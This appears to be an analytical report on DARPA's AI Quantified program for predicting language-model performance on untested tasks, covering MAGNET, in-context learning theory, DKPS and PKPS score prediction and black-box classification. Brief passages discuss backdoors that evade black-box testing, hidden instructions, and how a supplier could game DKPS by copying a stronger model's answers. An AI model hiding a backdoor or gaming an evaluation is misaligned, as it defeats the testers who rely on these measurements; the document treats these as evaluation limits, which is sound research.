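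One advantage of notes over retraining is that people can read and delete them. If an agent with fixed weights starts to misbehave, its operators can erase its notes and return to exactly the system they tested, although they lose whatever it has learned since.

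## How AI Quantified is built

A tester with 30 days to assess a new language model can try only a small fraction of the tasks that the armed forces might give it. In DARPA's AI Quantified program (AIQ), teams try to predict how well a model will do on untested tasks from its results on others. DARPA's solicitation, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), hypothesizes that mathematics and measurement together will allow "guaranteed quantification of AI capabilities." In principle, the guarantee concerns the prediction and not the model's skill, so a theory succeeds if it correctly predicts that a model will fail at long division.

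DARPA's *Creating the AIQ Test* (2024), which announced the program, compared this ambition to the mathematics behind bridges, jets and rockets. Engineers can calculate how much load a bridge will carry before anyone drives over it because they have well-tested laws about steel and concrete. Nobody has comparable laws for what a network learns from a trillion words of text, so AIQ's theory teams have to find the laws as well as apply them.

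### The case against current evaluation

DARPA calls the best existing evaluation methods "ad hoc" and says they deal only with the simplest capabilities and have no rigorous theory behind them.

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly when models reach a certain size, which would make them impossible to predict from smaller models. DARPA cites a 2023 paper by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, who traced such jumps to the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model has to work out a ten-digit map reference and gets each digit right with probability $p$, independently of the others. It gets the whole reference right with probability $p^{10}$. As $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99, that probability rises from 0.1 percent to 3, 35 and 90 percent. Steady improvement on each digit therefore looks like a leap if the test gives credit only for perfect answers.

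DARPA concludes that bad metrics caused the unpredictability, which is only partly right. For someone who needs all ten digits, the strict score is the right metric, and a useless model really does become a useful one. But an evaluator who also tracks accuracy on single digits can anticipate the jump in the strict score.

The other example is a set of simple prompts that make language models repeat their training data, sometimes thousands of characters at a time. Larger models seem to leak more. An intelligence agency that trained a model on secret reports would have reason to worry. But the example is an odd argument against testing, because researchers discovered the leak by testing.

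### Three levels of prediction

DARPA divides the task into three levels: specific problems, classes of problems and natural classes.

At the level of specific problems, a tester knows how a model did on one question and wants to predict how it will do on closely related ones. For example, if a model correctly works out how many trucks a convoy needs to carry 90 tons of fuel, will it still be right if someone changes the numbers or rewords the question? DARPA suggests several kinds of mathematics for making such predictions but doesn't require any of them.

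- Lipschitz continuity, the property behind some of the robustness certificates for images, could also apply to language. Suppose questions are points in a space where similar questions lie close together, and the model's chance of being right changes by at most 0.5 per unit of distance. If it is right 95 percent of the time on the original question, it is right at least 90 percent of the time on any question within a distance of 0.1. At a distance of 2, the bound says nothing.
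- Limits on curvature work in a similar way. They restrict how sharply a model's behavior can bend between two tested points.
- Empirical scaling laws are curves that relate a model's loss (roughly, how badly it predicts the next word) to its size and the amount of training data. DARPA wants to connect the loss to capabilities. These curves often fit well, but they are regularities in past data and not theorems.
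- Information bounds can prove that a model *can't* do something. A textbook example is Fano's inequality. If there are $M$ equally likely answers and the model's output carries $I$ bits of information about which one is right, then

$$\Pr[\text{wrong}] \ge 1 - \frac{I+1}{\log_2 M}.$$

With 1,024 possible answers and 4 bits, the model must be wrong at least half the time.

The hard part of applying Lipschitz bounds to language is choosing how to measure the distance between two texts. Adding "not" to a question changes only three letters but can reverse the answer, and a question can be completely reworded and still mean the same thing.

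The next level up concerns classes of problems, such as arithmetic or questions about logistics, and tasks that combine several of them. A model might have to read a supply report in French, convert the units, add up the loads and write an order. Testing every combination is impractical, since a list of 100 skills contains 3.9 million sets of four. DARPA therefore wants to predict performance on combinations from performance on the parts.

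Suppose the model manages each of four skills 95 percent of the time, and a task succeeds only if all four do. If the failures are independent, the task succeeds 81 percent of the time. If they can be related in any way, the success rate could be anywhere from 80 to 95 percent, so a useful prediction needs some theory of how the failures are related. Even that range assumes that each skill works as well in combination as it does alone, which is often uncertain. For this level, DARPA suggests methods for inferring a model's hidden skills from its answers, citing a 2023 theory by Arora and Goyal about how complex skills emerge. It also suggests combinatorics, topology and geometric methods for finding places where the local dimension of the data changes.

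At the level of natural classes, a tester instead starts with a class of problems and asks which kind of model suits it. DARPA's example is whether Llama or Phi-2, two open language models from Meta and Microsoft, would do better on logical reasoning. The suggested mathematics includes algebraic geometry, perturbation theory and optimal transport, the theory of how to move one distribution onto another most efficiently. A transformer, the network design behind most language models, represents each piece of text as a point, and every layer moves the points. Mathematicians can study this movement as a flow and may be able to derive facts about a design before anyone trains it.

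The Llama example is a poor test of that idea. Both models are transformers, and they differ in size and training data as well as in design, so a team could pick the right one for reasons unrelated to architecture. A cleaner test would be to train two designs on the same data.

### What the 5 percent target requires

For specific problems, a theory's predictions should fall within 5 percent of the test value. It is unclear from DARPA's text whether this means 5 percentage points or 5 percent of the value. The difference is small for a model that scores 80 percent, where a prediction must lie between 75 and 85 on the first reading and between 76 and 84 on the second. For a model that scores 10 percent, the ranges are 5 to 15 and 9.5 to 10.5. Just measuring the score that precisely would take about 140 questions for the wider range and 14,000 for the narrower one.

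Neither reading is strict for a very reliable system. If the theory predicts that a model will be right 99 percent of the time and it is right 95 percent of the time, the prediction meets the target, even though the model fails five times as often as predicted, which would matter to a commander. The target as worded also lacks a confidence level, so a prediction that meets it is not yet a guarantee.

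The target's difficulty depends almost entirely on which questions the evaluators hold back. DARPA suggests leave-k-out cross-validation, in which evaluators hide $k$ results, have the theory predict them from the others, and repeat with a different set. Suppose a benchmark has 5,000 questions, the evaluators hide 1,000 at random, and the model scores 80 percent. The plain average of the other 4,000 results, which requires no theory, will then pass more than 99 percent of the time on either reading. A pass is impressive only if the theory works from far fewer results or the hidden questions differ systematically from the visible ones, for instance because they are harder or come from another field.

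At the other two levels, evaluators score how well a theory predicts the model's responses for classes of problems, and whether it picks the model that performs best for natural classes.

DARPA amended the solicitation several times in the summer of 2024, but the changes seem to have been minor. *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)*, a summary of the fourth amendment by the funding site Grantexec, lists the same three levels, with deadlines a few days later than the original ones.

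### Theory teams and testers

AIQ has two technical areas, TA1 and TA2. TA1 teams develop the theory, and DARPA expected mathematicians, statisticians or theoretical computer scientists to lead them. TA2 teams test the theories, and DARPA wanted them to include specialists in AI evaluation, including cognitive and behavioral scientists. No organization may work on both areas, even as a subcontractor, so none tests its own theories.

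1. A theory team derives a result about how models generalize and lists the assumptions behind it.
2. It writes software that turns the result into predictions, and tries the software on its own data.
3. It hands the software to the evaluation team, which has defined the interface.
4. The evaluation team runs large models on questions the prediction did not use, and compares the scores with the predictions.
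5. Methods that work become part of a larger set of evaluation tools. A government team helps to design the tests.

The solicitation named Llama as the main model for evaluation, to be used alongside at least one of Phi-2, ViT, LLaVA, Kosmos-2 and Stable Diffusion. DARPA chose these models to cover language, images and combinations of the two, and to include different developers and designs. All are old by the standards of late 2026, so a theory that fits only these models would be of little use.

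The models are also open, whereas the Pentagon mostly buys proprietary ones. In the official notice, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2024), DARPA said that the goal was to assess capabilities "without access to internals" and that open models would speed this up because their architecture is similar. For the evaluation, DARPA planned to "close" the models by fine-tuning them, presumably so that the theory teams would no longer know the exact weights.

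This goal limits what the guarantees can cover. A tester who queries a model can find two similar questions that it answers very differently, but can't show that the untested questions contain no such pair. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that any efficient search of this kind can miss a well-hidden backdoor. A guarantee made without access to the model's internals therefore has to be statistical or assume something about how the supplier built the model.

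### The teams and their awards

The evaluation team is Kitware, a software company that also writes tools for the Pentagon's JATIC test software. It won the TA2 contract, HR001125CE017, in May 2025. The contract can pay at most $3,715,656, according to SAM Daily's reprint of the federal award notice, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025). The contract database HigherGov reports in *HR001125CE017* (2025) that the current award was worth about $2.0 million in May 2025 and that DARPA had committed $0.9 million.

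SRI International won a $1,768,725 contract (HR001125CE020) the same month, according to SAM Daily. The notice doesn't list a technical area, but theory is more likely, given Kitware's role and the rule against overlap.

Some university teams can be identified from the acknowledgments in their papers. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) lists AIQ grant HR00112520041 to Cengiz Pehlevan of Harvard, along with a grant from DIAL, a separate DARPA program. Another AIQ award is numbered HR00112520026.

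Another team may also belong to the program. *UMD Researchers Part of Team Receiving $1.8M DARPA Award* describes a University of Maryland project with New York University on guarantees for language models. Soheil Feizi, Furong Huang and Andrew Wilson are studying whether a model's answers stay stable when the wording changes, how well it handles unfamiliar tasks and how well it withstands attempts to trick it. The work fits AIQ closely, but the university doesn't name the program.

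The Kitware and SRI contracts total at most $5.5 million. The whole program must cost much more, because Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) mentions "a large number of performer teams." DARPA planned AIQ as unclassified work, expected no limits on publishing fundamental research and encouraged open-source licenses, so outsiders should be able to check most of the theorems whether or not the evaluation scores are released.

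### MAGNET and its evaluation cards

Kitware's main product for AIQ is MAGNET, the Mathematical Assurance and Generative AI Network Evaluation Toolkit. It is meant to test whether a theory's guarantees hold in experiments when its assumptions are met, whereas an ordinary benchmark measures how well a model performs. MAGNET was still a prototype in December 2025, when Kitware presented the paper *MAGNET* at a workshop of the machine learning conference NeurIPS.

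Its basic unit is the evaluation card, a structured record of a claim, the conditions under which it applies and the details needed to test it. Kitware compares a card to a "contract" between developers and evaluators. For the convoy question, a card might specify the exact model version, the claim that the model will answer at least 90 percent of rewordings correctly, the assumption that every rewording lies within a distance of 0.1 of the original, and the test questions. MAGNET would then run the experiment and report whether the claim held. If the team has to complete the card before the test, it can't reinterpret its theory to fit the result.

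When a correct theorem fails a test, at least one of its assumptions is false for that model, or the software doesn't implement the theorem properly. Claims made with 95 percent confidence will also sometimes fail by chance, though. In 100 independent tests, 5 failures would be unremarkable, but 12 or more would happen by chance less than one time in a hundred.

Kitware also plans to generate difficult problems from outside a benchmark's usual domain, partly with adversarial methods. This would address the weakness of random hold-outs, where a plain average can predict the results. These problems fairly test only theories whose assumptions cover them, but a theory that excludes them may pass every test and still not help in the field.

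### ICML 2026 and the end of the first phase

Hu, Bottman and colleagues (2026) organized *Combining Theory and Benchmarks*, a workshop on predicting the performance of large models, held in Seoul on July 10, 2026, as part of the machine learning conference ICML. Brian Hu works at Kitware, and several other organizers are also involved in AIQ, according to Kitware's *Advancing the Science of Foundation Model Performance at ICML 2026* (2026). The workshop accepted more than 100 papers from a wide range of groups. Having a paper accepted or helping to organize the workshop is not evidence that a researcher received AIQ funding.

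Patrick Shafto, the DARPA program manager who runs AIQ, gave one of the four keynotes. In his abstract, *Combining theory and benchmarks*, he called current evaluation "almost exclusively empirical" and wrote that nobody can really forecast how a model will perform in use, let alone guarantee it. That is too pessimistic when test conditions match real ones, because standard statistical bounds work there. He promised to assess the program after one year and point out promising directions, but the abstract contains no scores against the 5 percent target.

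Kitware reports that the keynote covered recent work on Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Translating a proof into Lean by hand is slow, so the researchers have AI do it. Once a theorem is in Lean, other teams can build on it without rechecking it. This could matter a lot for a program whose main output is theorems, many of them long and some probably written with AI.

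Lean checks only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. It can confirm that a model with a certain smoothness will answer 90 percent of rewordings correctly, but experiments are needed to find out whether Llama has that smoothness. MAGNET complements Lean because it can expose assumptions that don't fit real models. Someone must also check that the formal statement in Lean expresses what the team meant.

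The program has two 18-month phases. The first covers specific problems and classes of problems, and ends with an evaluation. The second covers combinations of classes and architectures. DARPA told bidders to plan for a start on January 15, 2025, so the first phase would have ended in July 2026, but contracts came about four months later than that start date. Kitware's contract began on May 9, 2025. As of that month, HigherGov listed the contract's current end date as November 9, 2026, exactly 18 months after it began, and its latest possible end date as May 9, 2028.

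The first phase has therefore probably just ended, unless DARPA extended it. DARPA does not seem to have published the evaluation results or announced whether it is funding the second phase. The 2028 date shows only that Kitware's contract allows for that phase.

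## What AI Quantified has shown about predicting untested performance

DARPA has not published AIQ's official scores, but AIQ-funded researchers have released several papers. A Harvard group derived an exact formula for how well a simplified model performs on tasks unlike those it was trained on. A group around Hayden Helm and Carey Priebe of Johns Hopkins University predicts a real model's benchmark score from its answers to a few questions. AIQ also supports researchers who work on scaling laws, according to the acknowledgments in *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) and *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026).

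### A formula for learning from examples in a prompt

If a prompt lists five trucks with their loads and fuel consumption, then gives the load of a sixth, a language model can often estimate the sixth truck's consumption, even though the model was not trained on data about these trucks. Researchers call this in-context learning. The model's weights stay fixed while it does this, so it must have learned how to find the pattern during training.

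Mary Letey and colleagues at Harvard studied how well in-context learning works when the tasks in use differ from those in training. Their paper, *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, analyzes a model simple enough to solve exactly.

- A task is a hidden vector $w$ of $d$ numbers. Each example consists of a random input $x_i$ and an answer $y_i = \langle x_i, w\rangle$ plus noise, so the answer is a weighted sum of the numbers in the input.
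- A prompt contains $\ell$ examples of one task and a further input, whose answer the model must predict.
- The training data consist of $n$ prompts drawn from $k$ different tasks.
- The model is one layer of linear attention, a simplified form of the main operation in a transformer. Training it amounts to an ordinary regression.

The matrix $C_{\text{train}}$ describes how strongly the training tasks vary in each direction. For example, if fuel consumption always depends heavily on load and hardly at all on tire pressure, the tasks vary a lot in the first direction and little in the second. $C_{\text{test}}$ describes the test tasks in the same way. The average squared error is then

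$$e \simeq e_{\text{scalar}} + \frac{1}{d}\,\mathrm{tr}(C_{\text{test}}\,\mathcal{K}).$$

The scalar term depends on the overall strength of the test tasks but not on their directions. The second term measures misalignment. Letey and colleagues calculate the matrix $\mathcal{K}$ from $C_{\text{train}}$, the noise, and the numbers of tasks, prompts and examples. This matrix is largest in directions where the training tasks varied least, so tests that concentrate on those directions produce the largest errors. The formula becomes exact as $d$ grows, provided that $\ell/d$, $k/d$ and $n/d^2$ stay fixed, and it closely matched simulations with $d = 120$.

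A simpler measure, which replaces $\mathcal{K}$ with the inverse of $C_{\text{train}}$, shows the effect. The example has two directions, with $C_{\text{train}} = \mathrm{diag}(1.8, 0.2)$. The table's last column uses a better approximation, $(C_{\text{train}} + \sigma I)^{-1}$, where $\sigma$ accounts for noise and short prompts. With little noise and twice as many examples as dimensions, $\sigma$ is about 0.5.

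| Test tasks | $C_{\text{test}}$ | Simple measure | Allowing for short prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | diag(1.8, 0.2) | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Directions reversed | diag(0.2, 1.8) | 4.56 | 1.32 |
| Strong direction only | diag(2, 0) | 0.56 | 0.43 |

Reversing the directions makes the test much harder, although by less than the simple measure suggests. In the last row, a test that differs from the training tasks is easier than one that matches them exactly. Letey and colleagues proved that, for a model trained on more than $d^2$ prompts, the easiest test of a given strength is one in the strongest direction alone. The total variation bound would be useless here because the distance between the two task distributions is 1, the maximum.

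The formula also implies that a model trained on only a few different tasks can do better when those tasks are concentrated in fewer directions than the test tasks, as long as they are not too concentrated. The best training tasks are therefore not always the ones the model will meet in use. Making training more varied by adding tasks can also raise the error when the test tasks lie mainly in the weak directions.

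### From linear attention to a small transformer

Letey and colleagues then trained a two-layer transformer with ordinary attention on the same kind of problem, with $d = 20$. They compared its errors on a range of test distributions with four measures of misalignment. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation between each measure and the errors, which is 1 if the measure ranks the tests in exactly the order of their errors.

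| Measure | Rank correlation with error |
|---|---|
| Full misalignment term | 0.99 |
| Approximation with $\sigma$ | 0.98 |
| Simple measure, with the inverse of $C_{\text{train}}$ | 0.96 |
| Inverse of centered kernel alignment (CKA), a standard measure of similarity | 0.39 |

This is good evidence that the theory applies beyond the model it was derived for. But the full formula ranked the tests only slightly better than the simple measure, and a rank correlation shows only which tests are harder, not by how much. The test distributions also had the same main directions as the training distribution and differed only in how much the tasks varied along each.

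The guarantee covers average squared error on regression tasks with any $C_{\text{test}}$, including tasks far from the training tasks. Few results about learned systems cover such a wide range of new conditions. However, it requires that the answers be linear in the inputs and that the tester know both matrices. Nobody knows how to write down such a matrix for everything in a language model's training text, and specifying $C_{\text{test}}$ for a future war would require knowing a great deal about the war in advance.

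### A benchmark score from a few answers

Priebe's group works with real language models and needs no access to their internals. The group used a version of LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, that requires 2,047 answers from each model. In *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026) asked whether a tester could evaluate a new model with far fewer answers by using stored answers from models already evaluated on the same tasks. They acknowledge AIQ award HR00112520026.

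1. Choose $m$ questions from the benchmark and put them to the new model.
2. Turn every answer into a vector $g$. For a multiple-choice question, this is a 1 in the position of the chosen option and zeros elsewhere. For written answers, an embedding model produces about 3,000 numbers, which are similar for similar texts.
3. Calculate the distance between every two models $f_i$ and $f_j$:

$$D_{ij} = \sqrt{\sum_{q=1}^{m} \lVert g(f_i(q)) - g(f_j(q)) \rVert^2}.$$

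4. Place each model as a point in an eight-dimensional space so that the distances between points match $D$ as closely as possible. Statisticians call this step multidimensional scaling, and Helm and colleagues call the result a data kernel perspective space (DKPS).
5. Fit a linear regression that predicts the older models' known scores from their coordinates, then apply it to the new model.

On four multiple-choice questions, for example, the distance between two models is 0 if they agree on every question, 1.41 if they disagree on one, and 2.83 if they disagree on all four.

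The method assumes that models that give similar answers have similar scores, and it never checks whether the new model's answers are right. Skipping that check helps when grading requires an expert or an expensive simulation, but a dishonest supplier could exploit it by training a weak model to copy a strong model's answers to the chosen questions.

### The smoothness and coverage assumptions

For their theorem, Helm and colleagues replaced the regression with a simpler rule, which gives the new model the score of its nearest neighbor. They made two main assumptions. The first is smoothness: the benchmark scores of two models differ by at most $\gamma$ times the distance between them. The second is coverage: the older models come from a distribution that gives some probability to the neighborhood of every possible model, so a large enough collection will contain a close neighbor. The error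 then satisfies

$$|\hat y - y| \le \gamma\,(2c + \delta^*),$$

where $\delta^*$ is the measured distance to the nearest neighbor and $c$ is the largest error in any model's position. If $\gamma$ is 0.2, $c$ is 0.02 and the neighbor is 0.1 away, the prediction is off by at most 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points.

Adding older models brings the nearest neighbor closer, but it doesn't improve an estimate made by simply grading the $m$ answers, because that estimate depends on which questions the tester drew. The theorem therefore shows that the neighbor's score is the better prediction when there are enough older models.

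The result depends mostly on the smoothness assumption. If two models give identical answers to the chosen questions, the distance between them is 0, so the assumption requires them to have exactly the same score on the whole benchmark. With a single four-option question, only four scores would be possible across all models. Helm and colleagues say that for a subset of the questions the assumption holds "in a probabilistic sense", which is reasonable in practice but weaker than what the proof uses. With real models, some error will remain no matter how many more are added.

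If a model's answers to the same question vary randomly, the theorem requires the number of repeated answers to each question to grow faster than the cube of the number of models. For 95 models, that cube is about 857,000. One answer per question is enough if the model always gives the same answer, as in the experiments.

### Gains on LegalBench and losses on MATH

Helm and colleagues tested the regression on four parts of HELM-Lite, a public benchmark suite, using up to 95 models. To predict one model's score, they left out every other model from the same family, so a prediction for a new Llama model could not use results from an older one. The table gives the average absolute error on a scale from 0 to 1. The second column shows the error from guessing the average score of the other models without querying the new model.

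| Benchmark | Average of other models | 4 answers, graded | 4 answers, DKPS | 64 answers, graded | 64 answers, DKPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench | 0.093 | 0.196 | 0.068 | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 0.131 | 0.177 | 0.097 | 0.043 | 0.039 |
| WMT-14 (translation) | 0.049 | 0.075 | 0.027 | 0.020 | 0.016 |
| MATH | 0.234 | 0.167 | 0.105 | 0.039 | 0.070 |

With four of a model's answers on LegalBench, DKPS has about a third of the error of grading those answers. Most of that improvement requires no answers from the model, because guessing the average of the other models already reduces the error to 0.093. With one answer, DKPS reaches 0.090, which would take about 18 graded answers but is only 0.003 lower than the error with no answers.

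MATH provides better evidence that the method learns something about the new model. One answer reduces the error from 0.234 to 0.147, perhaps because a written solution reveals much more about a model than a choice between a few options.

With 64 answers on MATH, however, DKPS does much worse than simple grading. Grading keeps getting more accurate as the sample grows, while the DKPS regression's error levels off, which is expected if similar answers only roughly imply similar scores. Helm and colleagues also tried combining the two estimates, weighting the graded score by the share of the benchmark answered. The combination had an error of 0.061, still worse than grading alone, because with 64 of 437 questions answered, the more accurate graded score gets a weight of only 15 percent. Item response theory, a method from educational testing that accounts for each question's difficulty, did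 best, with an error of 0.031.

In all four benchmarks, the average error from grading 64 answers is below 5 percentage points. AIQ's 5 percent target is therefore a weak test of theory when a tester can ask that many questions from the same benchmark. DKPS is most useful when a tester can ask only a handful, such as when screening dozens of variants of a model before testing the best ones properly. The choice of questions then matters a lot. Helm and colleagues found that they could avoid bad sets of questions by trying many sets on the stored answers and keeping the one that best predicted the older models' scores.

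A newly released model may also be better than every model in the collection. The nearest-neighbor rule can't predict a score above the highest in the collection. The regression can, but the theorem doesn't cover the regression. Helm and colleagues reply that most users are evaluating less advanced models or checking that a modification has done no harm. That is probably true in general, but the Pentagon, which aims to deploy the latest models within 30 days of release, is an exception.

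The guaranteed property is the benchmark score, and the inputs are the questions on a fixed list. Given enough older models, the guarantee holds with an unspecified "high probability". Its main assumption is smoothness. The new model hasn't been tested on most of the listed questions, but they come from the same source as the tested ones. A good prediction for LegalBench therefore gives a commander no particular reason to trust the model on the rules of engagement.

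### Models that have answered different questions

DKPS requires every model to have answered the same questions, which is rare outside curated leaderboards. One compilation of 133 benchmarks has scores for only 23 percent of possible model-benchmark pairs. In November 2026, Helm, Ghosh and colleagues removed this requirement in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, with support from the same AIQ award.

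Their product kernel perspective space (PKPS) compares answers to similar questions as well as identical ones. The similarity of models $i$ and $j$ is a weighted average over all pairs of a question $q$ that $i$ answered and a question $q'$ that $j$ answered:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\sum_{q,q'} k(q,q')\; s\big(f_i(q), f_j(q')\big)}{\sum_{q,q'} k(q,q')}.$$

Here $s$ measures how similar the two answers are, and the weight $k$ measures how similar the questions are. The researchers used a bell-shaped weight, which is 1 for identical questions, 0.61 for questions one bandwidth apart and 0.01 for questions three bandwidths apart. The squared distance between the models is $A_{ii} + A_{jj} - 2A_{ij}$. The remaining steps are the same as before, except that the prediction is the average score of the five nearest models.

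If the bandwidth shrinks to zero, only identical questions count and PKPS becomes DKPS. The procedure chooses the bandwidth by testing options, including zero, on models with known scores, so it can always fall back on DKPS. This helps to explain one of the paper's theorems, which proves that PKPS is at least as accurate as DKPS with enough older models. The theorem also proves that PKPS is more accurate than DKPS when no two models share a question, provided that the answers carry some information about the score. Another theorem bounds the errors in the models' positions, and this bound quadruples if the average similarity between two models' questions halves.

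The researchers tested PKPS on 18 HELM-Lite tasks with 93 models, and on 16 tasks with 45 models from Every Eval Ever, a public collection of evaluation results. Each model answered its own random selection of questions on every task.

| Test | Grading | DKPS | PKPS | PKPS and grading combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM, 1 answer per task | 0.292 | 0.171 | 0.137 | 0.126 |
| HELM, 8 answers per task | 0.092 | 0.111 | 0.109 | 0.073 |
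| Every Eval Ever, 1 answer per task | 0.224 | 0.116 | 0.070 | 0.068 |
| Every Eval Ever, 8 answers per task | 0.081 | 0.078 | 0.060 | 0.050 |

PKPS has the advantage of using more answers than the row labels suggest. With one answer per task, it can use all 18 of a model's answers to predict each HELM score, whereas grading uses only the one answer from that task. With eight answers per task, grading is more accurate than PKPS on HELM, but combining the two is more accurate than either alone.

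PKPS can also predict a new model's score on a task the model has never attempted, using its answers to other tasks, which is closer to AIQ's purpose. The researchers tested this by hiding half of the scores on HELM. The best existing method, which predicts missing scores from patterns in the known ones, had an average error of 0.105. Combining it with PKPS reduced the error to 0.100, but the combination was better on only 9 of the 18 tasks, so the difference may be due to chance. With only ten models, the improvement was clearer, from 0.139 to 0.120. On Every Eval Ever, the combination reduced the error from 0.096 to 0.069 and did better on every task.

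A prediction that is off by 10 points on a task the model has not attempted is useful for deciding what to test next, but that error is twice AIQ's target. Such predictions also require other models' scores on the same task. If nobody has built a benchmark for supplying troops in the Arctic, there are no scores to work from.

The researchers hid scores at random, but they point out that in real data, whether a model has a score on a benchmark depends partly on who developed the model and how well people expect it to do. If suppliers publish mainly their good results, the missing scores will tend to be worse than the method predicts.

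### Finding what a supplier has not disclosed

Priebe's group has used the same kind of map to look for hidden properties of a model. *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization* (Helm, Ohata and Priebe, 2026), also funded by AIQ, considers how to classify a new model from its answers alone, given a collection of models known to have or lack some property.

The paper bounds the probability that the answers to $m$ random questions allow no better-than-chance classification:

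$$\Pr[\text{failure}] \le \sum_{l=1}^{r} \rho_l^{\,m} + \gamma(n).$$

The two kinds of model differ in $r$ relevant ways, and $\rho_l$ is the share of questions that reveal nothing about difference $l$. If there is one difference and half the questions reveal nothing about it, ten questions reduce the first term to 0.1 percent. The second term, $\gamma(n)$, shrinks only as the number $n$ of labelled models grows.

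In three experiments, classifiers did better than chance at detecting politically sensitive training data, access to restricted company documents, and a single hidden instruction to prefer natural, time-tested approaches when giving advice. For the restricted documents, a classifier trained on 80 labelled models had close to zero error after ten questions that the method had selected as informative.

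The most useful negative result comes from a simulation with 100 labelled models and ten relevant yes-or-no differences between them. Classification stayed near chance no matter how many questions the tester asked. The ten differences can combine in 1,024 ways, so most combinations had no example among the 100 models. Asking more questions cannot make up for a lack of comparable models, which would be a serious problem for a buyer whose new model resembles few existing ones.

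The bound also shows why this approach would work poorly on the backdoors that TrojAI studied. If one question in a million contains the trigger, bringing the first term down to 5 percent takes about three million questions. The instruction about natural approaches is much easier to find because it affects the answers to many ordinary questions.

### Whether similar inputs give similar outputs

Many of these methods depend on some kind of smoothness, which Browder, Duh, Priebe and colleagues tested more directly on translation in a related paper, *Data Kernel Perspective Space Performance Guarantees for Synthetic Data from Transformer Models* (2026). They used 1,000 English sentences from a translation model's training data and human translations of them into Zulu. They reduced each sentence to a point in two dimensions, picked four English sentences at random, and found the ten new sentences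 closest to the center of the four. If translation preserves the geometry, the machine translations of the ten should land inside the region marked out by the four human translations.

Over 500 repetitions, an average of 5.47 of the ten did. This is only weak evidence against smoothness, because reducing the original 1,024 dimensions to two loses most of the information, and the human and machine translations may differ systematically. But the result is also far from a performance guarantee. Despite its title, the paper mostly describes the bias and variance of translations and leaves their effect on later models to future work.

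### Predicting individual answers

Even an accurate benchmark score doesn't show which questions a model will get wrong. If a model is right on 80 percent of logistics questions, an officer with one question knows only that the answer has an 80 percent chance of being right. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) compares two self-driving systems to show why this matters. One detects pedestrians reliably by day but often fails at night. The other is better on average, but its failures follow no pattern. The first may be safer, because a person can take over at night.

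PredictaBoard tests "assessors", programs that estimate from a question alone whether a particular language model will answer it correctly. It is not an AIQ project, although its lead author had a grant from another DARPA program and the paper proposes using the benchmark to test the kind of guarantees AIQ seeks. The researchers trained simple assessors for 41 models on part of MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, and tested them on the rest.

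Most assessors performed close to chance. The best had an AUC of about 0.7, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Suppose a model is right on 75 percent of questions and the assessor's estimates for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. The table shows roughly how many questions the operator could then let the model answer.

| Accuracy required | Share of questions the model may answer |
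|---|---|
| 75% | 100% |
| 86% | 50% |
| 90% | 24% |
| 95% | 3% |

The experiments showed the same steep drop. The best pairs of model and assessor could handle a good share of questions at 80 percent accuracy, but far fewer at 90 percent and above.

The researchers then tested the assessors on BIG-Bench Hard, a different set of reasoning tasks, without retraining them. Their predictions got worse, especially in calibration, the match between estimated and actual success rates. The assessors that did best on MMLU-Pro were not the ones that did best on BIG-Bench Hard, so a tester couldn't have used the MMLU-Pro results to choose the best assessor for the new tasks.

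These assessors were basic classifiers without access to a model's internal activity, and the models date from 2024 or earlier, so better results are probably possible now. But unlike most of the experiments by Priebe's group, the test used questions from a benchmark that was not used to build the predictor.

### AIQ's results as guarantees

The table sets out the four parts of a guarantee for each of the main AIQ results.

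| Result | Property | Inputs | Confidence | Most doubtful assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context formula | Average squared error | Linear regression tasks of any mix | Exact in the limit of many dimensions | The tester knows the mix of tasks in training and in use |
| DKPS | Benchmark score | Questions on a known list | High, given enough older models | Models that answer alike have similar scores |
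| PKPS | Benchmark score | A benchmark that other models have taken | High, given enough older models | Scores are missing at random |
| Hidden properties | Better-than-chance classification | Models similar to the labelled ones | Calculable, apart from the term for too few labelled models | Ordinary questions reveal the property |

Testers cannot yet use any of these results to calculate, with a stated confidence, how well a real language model will perform in untested conditions. The Harvard formula covers new conditions, but only for regression tasks. The methods from Priebe's group apply to real models, but their theorems guarantee accuracy only with "enough" older models and don't specify how many that is. The errors measured for these methods are averages over existing benchmarks.

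After about 18 months of funded work, AIQ has had some success in predicting untested performance. The in-context formula correctly ranked the difficulty of new tests for a network it was not designed for, and AIQ needs similar results on a larger scale. DKPS and PKPS could save the Pentagon's testers time now, particularly if the testers combine the predictions with graded answers.

The teams also tested their own methods in all of these papers. AIQ's separate evaluation team could provide stronger evidence with MAGNET, its software for checking a theory's predictions. For example, the evaluators could write logistics problems after a theory team submits its software, then use them to test a model released after the submission. The theory team would have to commit in advance to a predicted score, a margin of error, a confidence level and the assumptions under which the prediction should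 hold.

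## Grants for learning theory from the service research offices and DARPA

The Harvard researchers who derived the in-context formula had support from AIQ and a second DARPA effort, DIAL. Many other theorists with defense money have no connection to AIQ. Their funding often comes from five-year grants from the armed services' research offices or from DARPA awards that last about 18 months.

### MURI grants

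The Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI) dates from 1985. The three service research offices write a list of topics, and teams of university researchers compete for a grant on one of them. The Office of Naval Research's *Department of Defense Multidisciplinary Research Program of the University Research Initiative (MURI)* (2025) opened the competition for fiscal 2026 and listed 22 topics, from fungal networks to hypersonic materials. The offices expected to spend about $170 million over five years, with typical grants of up to $1.5 million a year. Only US universities can receive the money, and program officers from the services stay closely involved after the award.

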